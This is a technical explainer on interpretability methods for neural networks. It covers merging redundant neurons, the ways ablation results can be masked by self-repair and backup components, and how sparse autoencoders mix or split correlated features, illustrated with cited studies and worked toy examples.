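Merging also works better than simple pruning in large language models, though both do some harm to the model. *DOTResize* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) reduces the number of coordinates in the activation vectors that pass between a model's layers. For each layer, it chooses which coordinates to keep, compares the activations of all coordinates on sample text, and blends the whole layer's signal into the kept ones, with similar coordinates contributing most to each blend.

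*Perplexity* rises as a model becomes worse at predicting the next token. The original Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.24. Without retraining, cutting its width by 20% raised this to 29.33 with simple pruning and 16.57 with merging. Merging avoided about 55% of the increase, so the discarded coordinates contained recoverable information. But perplexity was still more than two and a half times the original, which suggests that most of them were not redundant copies.

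Pruning can also harm some classes more than others. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, so a small drop in average accuracy could hide a large drop for one class.

### Penalties against correlated neurons

One could try to prevent duplicates during training instead of removing them afterward. *DeCov*, a penalty introduced in 2015, adds the covariances between a layer's neurons to the training loss. The diffused-redundancy researchers trained one ResNet50 with DeCov and eight with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected both methods to increase redundancy by spreading information across the layer, but neither made much difference.

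This is limited evidence about DeCov, because they tried only one strength of the penalty and measured accuracy on random subsets, not the number of matching pairs. A penalty on pairs could remove close copies and still leave redundancy like that in n1 to n4. If a layer's activations vary in only 50 directions, at most 50 of its active neurons can be mutually uncorrelated, however many neurons it has. To satisfy the penalty, the network would have to silence the others or encode additional signals that might have nothing to do with the task.

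### Fewer neurons to read, less protection

Merging duplicate neurons makes a network easier to inspect. In the 1,000-neuron layer with 356 groups, an analyst would have about a third as many neurons to interpret. Removing neurons does not bring the same gain when redundancy is spread over the layer. Keeping any two of n1 to n4 makes the layer smaller, but n2 and n4 each mix both signals, while n1 and n3 each carry only one.

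How much merging duplicate neurons hurts a network depends on whether the copies are exact. Five exact copies make the same errors, so their average is no more accurate than any one of them, and merging them loses nothing. If five neurons carry the same signal with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, their average has noise of 0.22, so keeping only one neuron more than doubles the noise. Doimo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 give an idea of the size of this effect. Complete networks with 512 neurons in the last layer had a test error of 3.9%, and those with 128 had 4.8%. Random subsets above the critical size did about as well as complete networks of the same width.

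Even exact copies can protect a network against damage to individual neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". They switched off almost all the other neurons of the same type in the six layers concerned, then removed different combinations of the six. The table shows the *KL divergence* from the model's original predictions, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are unchanged:

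| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Not every group works this way, since removing one particular neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The six "an" neurons lie in six different layers, so comparing neurons within a layer would not have found them. One also can't merge them by adding their outgoing weights, because each receives different inputs.

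An analyst who only wants to interpret a network can usually get most of the benefit of merging without changing the network. The analyst can group matching neurons, add up each group's contributions to the next layer on each example, and study each group as one unit. The network keeps the averaging and spare copies that duplicate neurons provide, and a mistaken grouping can't alter its predictions.

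Merging makes more sense when the aim is a smaller or faster network. The analyst should compare the network's outputs before and after the merge on held-out examples, class by class, and on examples where redundant inputs disagree. Merging gives the remaining neuron the total outgoing weight of its group, so any imbalance between signals remains unless the analyst also retrains the output layer.

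## How to read ablations when other components can compensate

*Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's activation to measure the component's effect on the output. The measured effect can be near zero even for a component that carries much of the answer, when other components can compensate for its loss. For example, the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can compensate for one another.

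### Three ways to remove a component

*Zero ablation* sets an activation to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a reference set of examples, and *resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another example, usually chosen at random.

Zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for a neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is 11 on positive examples and 9 on negative ones, the two classes are equally common, and the output is the activation minus 10. Mean ablation makes the output 0 on every example, which removes only the neuron's information about the class. Zero ablation makes the output −10, because it also removes the mean activation of 10 that the rest of the network relies on. Resampling gives 1 or −1 at random, so half of the replacements change nothing and the analyst has to average over many draws.

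The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set used to compute the average. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One name always occurs twice in these sentences, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name is repeated. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different names.

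### A sum and a maximum

Suppose two neurons, h1 and h2, both have an activation of 1 when the answer is present, and an analyst uses zero ablation:

| Output | Intact | Without h1 | Without h2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(h1, h2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(h1, h2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the output is the sum of two duplicate neurons, removing either one halves it. If the output is their maximum, removing either one changes nothing and removing both eliminates the output, so one-at-a-time ablation assigns zero importance to two neurons that jointly produce all of it. If the output is their minimum, removing either one eliminates it, so ablation attributes the whole output to each neuron. The individual effects add up to the joint effect only for the sum.

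In the case of the maximum, both neurons are active throughout, so neither is a reserve. Removing h1 does not change h2. The maximum hides the loss. Probabilities can also hide a loss. If two neurons each add 5 to a classifier's margin, removing one halves the margin but lowers the probability of the correct class only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Researchers therefore usually measure effects on *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

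### Direct and total effects

A transformer's components are *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and *MLP layers*, which consist of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, *layer normalisation* divides the stream by a measure of its size, and the model converts the result into a logit for each possible next token.

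The residual stream is a sum, so if we hold the normalisation fixed, each component adds its own share to a token's logit. This share is the component's *direct effect*. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when we ablate the component and recompute everything after it.

A head's direct effect is the amount it directly adds to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount if later components didn't change their outputs in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference between the direct effect and the actual drop *self-repair*. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

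*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two toy models to show that at least two mechanisms could give a component a direct effect on the output but no total effect. Suppose an early component contributes 2. In the *erasure* model, a later component always contributes the opposite of what the early one does, so the output is 0 with or without the early one. In the other model, the later component contributes 0 when the early one is present and 2 when it is ablated, so the output is 2 either way. In both models, the early component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.

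### Backup heads in a name task

GPT-2 small is a language model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads it uses to complete the sentences about Mary and John. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56. Three heads, which they called *name movers*, had large positive direct effects on this difference. These heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

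Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though it should have ruined performance. The researchers then repeated their search in the damaged model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects, which they called *backup name movers*. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers in the intact model. One of the others copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so the backups were not simply duplicates.

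In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads on new prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The heads therefore combine in a way that is between a sum and a maximum, and the backups as a group already contributed a little before the name movers were removed.

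### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after.

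*The Hydra Effect* gives examples in which ablating one attention layer increased the direct effect of a later one. This response is called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this token was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

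The balance between the two responses changed with depth. Direct effect and compensation were most closely related at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers erasing less, and very little from other attention layers.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backup behaviour, because it trains a model to work with parts missing. The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small, since it favours spreading a signal over several neurons.

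### Self-repair across heads and models

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in several model families and with up to a million tokens per model. A head usually matters on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens nothing compensated, and on others the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

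Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair. Attention and MLP layers run side by side in these models, so only the final normalisation comes after such a head. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, then

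change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed.

On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The size of the distortion also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

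Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons often account for much of it. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of compensating neurons from one set of prompts may be of little use for another.

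### Duplicates, backups and counterweights

Suppose component A contributes 2 to a logit and an analyst ablates it. The table shows three ways in which another component, B, could behave:

| Role of B | B's contribution before | B's contribution after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Counterweight | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

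The backup and the counterweight each change by 1.4, and the output falls by 0.6 in both cases. To tell them apart, the analyst needs either B's contribution before the ablation or the effect of removing B alone. Removing only the backup leaves the output unchanged, while removing only the counterweight raises it by 1.4.

A duplicate is active in the intact network, so comparing activations can reveal it, but this may not reveal an ideal backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, in which case only removing the primary component distinguishes the two.

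Compensation in a real model can mix several mechanisms. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each contributed in the name task. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name. Later responses restored 0.97 logits:

- 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less.
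- 0.51 was the net change in all other heads and MLP layers.
- The remaining 0.14 came from normalisation.

The 0.51 should not be read as the work of backups alone, because an MLP layer that erases less also counts towards it.

Compensation also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Compensation restored slightly more than the whole loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but in the 12-billion-parameter model the output still fell by about 0.38 logits. An analyst who compared only total effects could conclude that the smaller model barely uses these heads, even though the heads had lost the same direct contribution in both models.

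### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is the ordinary behaviour of counterweights. A single ablation compares only two states of the network, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on once the damage is severe enough or responds in proportion to the signal it receives. The researchers therefore varied the damage in steps.

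They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the *core*, that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to a chosen value v, and defined the dose as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here, m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to the partner's value.

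Ordinary ablations also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. The neuron described earlier has an activation of 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones. For this neuron, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives −10 on a true statement and +10 on a false one, so it makes the signal ten times as large in both cases and also reverses it on the true statement. Mean ablation can miss the intended dose of 0 when a pair's two activations are close together. In the researchers' data, it gave doses as large as 5.1.

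At each dose λ, they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. Most were single neurons, and the rest were other directions in the weights. For doses between −1 and +1, they fitted a straight line to each component's contribution, a constant plus γλ. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

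For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the average of the fitted lines for true and false statements is −0.22 − 0.73λ. The neuron contributes −0.95 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.22 when the core carries no signal about the verdict (λ = 0), and +0.51 when that signal is reversed (λ = −1). Removing the signal mostly removes the neuron's opposition, but someone who recorded only the change of 0.73 could mistake the neuron for a backup.

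The result applies most directly to Wang and colleagues' backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and they list five of these as backup name movers. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

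This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after severe damage, but weaker evidence that the backup heads normally oppose the answer. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the signal falls, which can be true even if the head already helped a little before the damage. Gong and colleagues' figures for the eight backups, 0.57 before the damage and 1.68 after, suggest that this is true of the group, although these figures are direct effects and Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects.

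The doses used for testing also lay between those used for fitting, and curves through the same points predicted the results at the test doses better than straight lines did. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 68 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are. They acknowledge that some components may act only after an ablation.

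They did not repeat the experiments on the Hydra effect or on self-repair in ordinary text. The MLP layers and neurons that erase less in those studies fit their account, but whether it also explains the growth of later attention layers in Chinchilla remains untested. Even under their account, the total effect of ablating one component still understates its direct contribution, whether a counterweight or a backup makes up the difference.

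### A procedure for testing components

1. Measure direct effects in the intact network before ablating anything. A large positive effect marks a component for further tests even if removing it changes little, and a large negative one marks a possible counterweight.
2. Ablate components singly and in sets. If a joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, the components may be substitutes. If it is smaller, they may depend on each other, as with the minimum.
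3. Keep the first important set removed and search again. Add what turns up to the set and repeat until nothing new matters.
4. Repeat the main results with mean and resample ablation, and with the normalisation held fixed.
5. Test whether the components are sufficient for the output as well as necessary.

The first step misses components that act only through later ones, such as heads that determine where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues traced these by *path patching*, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network.

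For the third step, Gong and colleagues rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the primary set is removed. In the example with the maximum, removing h2 has an effect of 0 while h1 is present and 1 after h1 is removed, so h2's score is 1. In a test on 141 candidate heads, including eight known backups, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was not simply finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

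They also checked that the selected heads caused the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs so those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The same check works for counterweights because it blocks responses of either sign.

Holding the normalisation fixed also improved the ranking, from 94% to 98%. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding it fixed, and advise against zero ablation because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

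### Necessary and sufficient components

To test whether a component is necessary, an analyst runs the original prompt but inserts the component's activation from an altered prompt. The sufficiency test inserts the component's original activation into a run on the altered prompt. Suppose the output is max(h1, h2), and both neurons are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Inserting h1's altered activation into the original run leaves the output at 1, so h1 is not necessary. Inserting its original activation into the altered run raises the output from 0 to 1, so h1 is sufficient. The same is true of h2. If the output is min(h1, h2) instead, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient, because the output is 1 only when both neurons are 1.

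*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sufficiency and necessity tests differ by an *interaction*, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the others. For the maximum, h1's sufficiency score is 1 and the interaction is −1, so its necessity score is 0. Negative interactions likewise cause the necessity test to miss the backup name movers.

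The choice of test can change the whole ranking of heads. In the name task, when the altered prompts used unrelated names, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the altered prompts only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. Smaller changes to a prompt therefore make the tests agree more closely, but they also leave more of the original information in place.

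An explanation can pass a sufficiency test and still be incomplete. If two identical circuits can each produce the answer, either one passes alone. Wang and colleagues tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. A simplified circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, but the gap widened when they removed the name movers from both. Their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, passed that test but failed on some sets of heads found by a deliberate search, with gaps of up to 3.09.

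### The cost of searching sets

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so ablating them one at a time takes 144 tests. Ablating every pair would take 10,296 tests, every set of three 487,344, and every set of any size about 2 × 10⁴³. For neurons, a single large layer has tens of millions of pairs. Each test also has to cover many prompts.

Even testing every pair can miss redundancy. If the output is the maximum of three equal neurons, it changes only when all three are removed. Searching again after a removal takes much less compute. Gong and colleagues' method needs two reference runs and two more per candidate, or 284 runs for 141 heads, each over the whole set of prompts. It captures interactions with the entire removed set, but it needs a good starting set, chosen from direct effects, similar activations or prior knowledge. It can also miss two new backups that compensate for each other.

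Ablations of larger sets of components are also harder to interpret. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. Removing many components moves a network far from its normal state, and some of the removed heads may have been lowering the logit difference. Set ablations therefore need controls, such as random sets of the same size and a check for damage on unrelated text.

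### What a null result says about an input's route

If ablating a component doesn't change the output, then the output didn't depend on that component for those examples and that replacement value, when the other components could respond. The input's signal may still pass through the component in the intact network, where a substitute may also carry the signal or another component may cancel what this one adds.

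Suppose h1 takes input x1, h2 takes input x2, and the output is max(h1, h2). In the data, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and both are 1 when the answer is present. Removing h1 has no effect on those examples because h2 produces the same output. But x1 still has a route to the output through h1. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is 1 with h1 and 0 without it. Repeating ablations on examples where redundant inputs differ can reveal such routes, but the results should be interpreted cautiously because these examples lie outside the data.

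If changing an input alters the output but ablating any single component does not, the input's signal probably reaches the output by several routes. Ablating several components together can test this. A null result from ablating one component is stronger evidence that it doesn't matter if its direct effect is near zero, ablating it still changes nothing once the other known routes are ablated, and inserting its activation from the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt does not restore any of the original output.

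Despite these problems, a small ablation effect is evidence that a component matters little. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation rarely makes a major component look irrelevant. The risk of overlooking an important component is greatest on narrow tasks where compensation is nearly complete, and for components whose measured effects are close to the analyst's cut-off.

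## What sparse autoencoders recover when features are correlated

Neurons and attention heads are awkward units for tracing an input's effect, because many neurons can carry the same signal and one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations in other units. For each list of activations x, its encoder computes a number zⱼ for each of thousands of *latents*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a sum:

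x̂ = b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, b is a constant, and the set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping few latents active, either with an L1 penalty on the z values or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Researchers hope that each latent stands for one *represented feature* (feature for short), a property of the data that the network encodes internally. If 26 neurons all respond to colour, colour is one direction with 26 non-zero entries, so a single latent could represent it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

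Correlation between the features themselves is harder to deal with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The weights on two identical inputs are undetermined for the same reason. An autoencoder can also mix features that only tend to occur together.

### One latent and two features

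*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when a sparse autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features. In its simplest case, f1 and f2 are perpendicular unit vectors. The activations are f1 on 30% of tokens, f1 + f2 on 10%, and zero on the rest, so f2 never occurs without f1. The autoencoder has one latent, whose encoder and decoder share the unit vector d. It reconstructs an activation x as (d·x)·d, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)².

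| Direction of the latent | Error on f1 alone | Error on f1 + f2 | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96·f1 + 0.29·f2 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| 0.71·f1 + 0.71·f2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

The second row is the minimum. A latent that represents only f1 misses f2 completely whenever f2 occurs. Adding some f2 to the latent causes a small error on the common tokens but more than halves the large error on the rare ones. The researchers call this mixing *feature hedging*.

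An L1 penalty hardly changes the result. The average activation is 0.400 for the pure latent and 0.412 for the mixture, so with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the mixture's penalty is only 0.001 higher, while its error is 0.030 lower. Both latents are active on the same tokens, because f2 occurs only with f1.

To see what happens when f2 can occur alone, suppose the latent simply switches on whenever f1 is present. The best constant b is then the average activation on tokens without f1, and the best direction is the average with f1 minus the average without it. The share of f2 in that direction is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

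| Relation of f2 to f1 | Chance of f2 with f1 | Chance of f2 without f1 | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f1 |
| Only occurs with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | f1 + 0.2·f2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f1 + 0.1·f2 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f1 − 0.1·f2 |

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent autoencoders on all four cases and found mixing with the same signs. In the anti-correlated case, the latent for f1 carries a negative amount of f2. A stronger penalty did not remove it, because subtracting f2 never makes the latent active on more tokens. The penalty helped in the third case, where a latent containing some f2 would also be active when only f2 is present. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly in the last two cases.

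### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time had a squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would choose the wrong dictionary.

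In the language models tested, classifiers that read only a small set of latents detected known concepts best when the autoencoder had about 200 latents active per token. Public autoencoders often use fewer than 100, so many of them probably mix correlated features.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had carried part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions. Their score is the average size of this shift, minus the shift along 64 random directions.

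On Gemma-2-2B, the score was much higher for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but it stayed above zero at 65,536. This drop with width fits the theory. A score slightly above zero is weaker evidence, because new latents lie along directions that are common in the data, and ordinary training noise is probably larger along those directions than along random ones.

They also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it became active on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Before the addition, someone could have labelled that old latent "rel" without noticing that its direction also carried part of "stylesheet".

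### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII. Each of these latents may be correct, but an analyst who removes only one will underestimate the total effect of base64.

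Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time. In GPT-2, they decomposed a latent for Einstein into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures".

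*Feature absorption* happens when a specific latent encodes part of a general feature and the general latent stays inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a general latent in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the general latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

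Sparsity causes absorption because one latent can represent two features with a lower penalty than two latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. Two separate latents, each with an activation of 1, have a total L1 penalty of 2. One latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the token just as well with an activation of 1.41, which is also its penalty. This substitution works when one feature implies the other, as "short" implies "starts with S".

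| | What goes wrong | Example | In a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A latent carries part of a feature that has no latent of its own | "rel" carries part of "stylesheet" | Less common |
| Splitting | Several narrow latents replace a general one | Base64 becomes letters, digits and ASCII | More common |
| Absorption | A general latent is inactive where a specific one carries its feature | "Starts with S" is inactive on "short" | More common |

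Changing the width therefore reduces either hedging or absorption and worsens the other. A *matryoshka* autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations by itself. This discourages absorption, but the inner dictionaries hedge more because they are narrow.

*Feature Hedging* proposes giving the loss at each level of a matryoshka autoencoder its own weight. Hedging adds part of the specific features to a general latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts part of them, so a suitable weight can make the two cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered all four almost perfectly. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight suited them all. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level produced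 better results on several benchmarks than a standard autoencoder or an ordinary matryoshka one. Higher weights worked better on one benchmark, which tests the removal of spurious correlations, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

### Agreement between seeds

If sparse autoencoders recovered a network's true features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

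Later studies compared only decoder directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders for each setting on a small Pythia model.

| Study | Network and number of latents | Agreement |
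|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 42% shared by two seeds |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | 30% shared by two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, with 64 active | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, with 256 active | 3% in both other runs |

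The percentages are not directly comparable because the matching rules differ. But in all these studies, longer training increased agreement, and allowing more active latents reduced it. The type of autoencoder also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues found that with an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and about as many active latents, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, though the reconstruction was worse. More training did not eliminate the unstable latents in their main setting, where about 8% remained after 10 billion tokens.

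Autoencoders can also reconstruct about equally well while learning different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the full-data version's, but in one type of autoencoder only 29% of the latents matched.

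### What agreement can prove

A latent that reappears across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues also found that matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. But agreement does not show that a latent stands for a single feature. In the toy model, the loss has one minimum, at 0.96·f1 + 0.29·f2, so training should produce the same mixture from every seed. That mixture would also count as a match for f1, because it is only 17° away and the usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows up to 46°. In all three seed studies, the runs also trained on the same text in the same order, so the correlations in the data were the same for every run.

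Autoencoders trained with different seeds may disagree and still have found something real. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that unstable latents from different seeds occupy similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. The same happened in artificial data where 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders can recover the same plane with different axes, much as different pairs of the neurons n1 to n4 in the earlier example determine the same two signals.

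A latent can have a convincing description even if other training runs don't find it. In Paulo and Belrose's study, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but it had no close counterpart in the autoencoder trained with the other seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents reappeared in other runs, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

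These comparisons retrain only the autoencoder. Retraining the network itself could change which features it represents, so even if the dictionaries agree for one version of the network, they may not apply to the next.

### How a label can mislead

Analysts usually label a latent from the examples on which it is most active. In the toy model with the 0.96/0.29 mixture, those are the tokens that contain both features, so an analyst cannot tell from them whether to label the latent f1, f2 or both. Suppose a later layer uses only f2, but the analyst labels the latent f1 because it is active whenever f1 is present. Removing the latent's contribution lowers the amount of f2 by 0.36 on tokens with both features, and by 0.28 on tokens with f1 alone, where there was no f2 to remove. The analyst would conclude that the output depends on f1, and might trace the output back to an input that does not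 influence it.

Absorption can cause the opposite error. Removing the "starts with S" latent has no effect on "short", because that latent is already inactive there, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the word's first letter.

### Checking what a latent carries

The most direct check uses examples where one of the correlated features is present without the other. The mixed latent has an activation of 0.96 on f1 alone and 0.29 on f2 alone, so presenting f2 without f1 reveals the mixture. The analyst should include examples where the latent activates weakly or not at all, as well as those where it activates most strongly, because absorption can leave a latent inactive on examples where it would be expected to activate.

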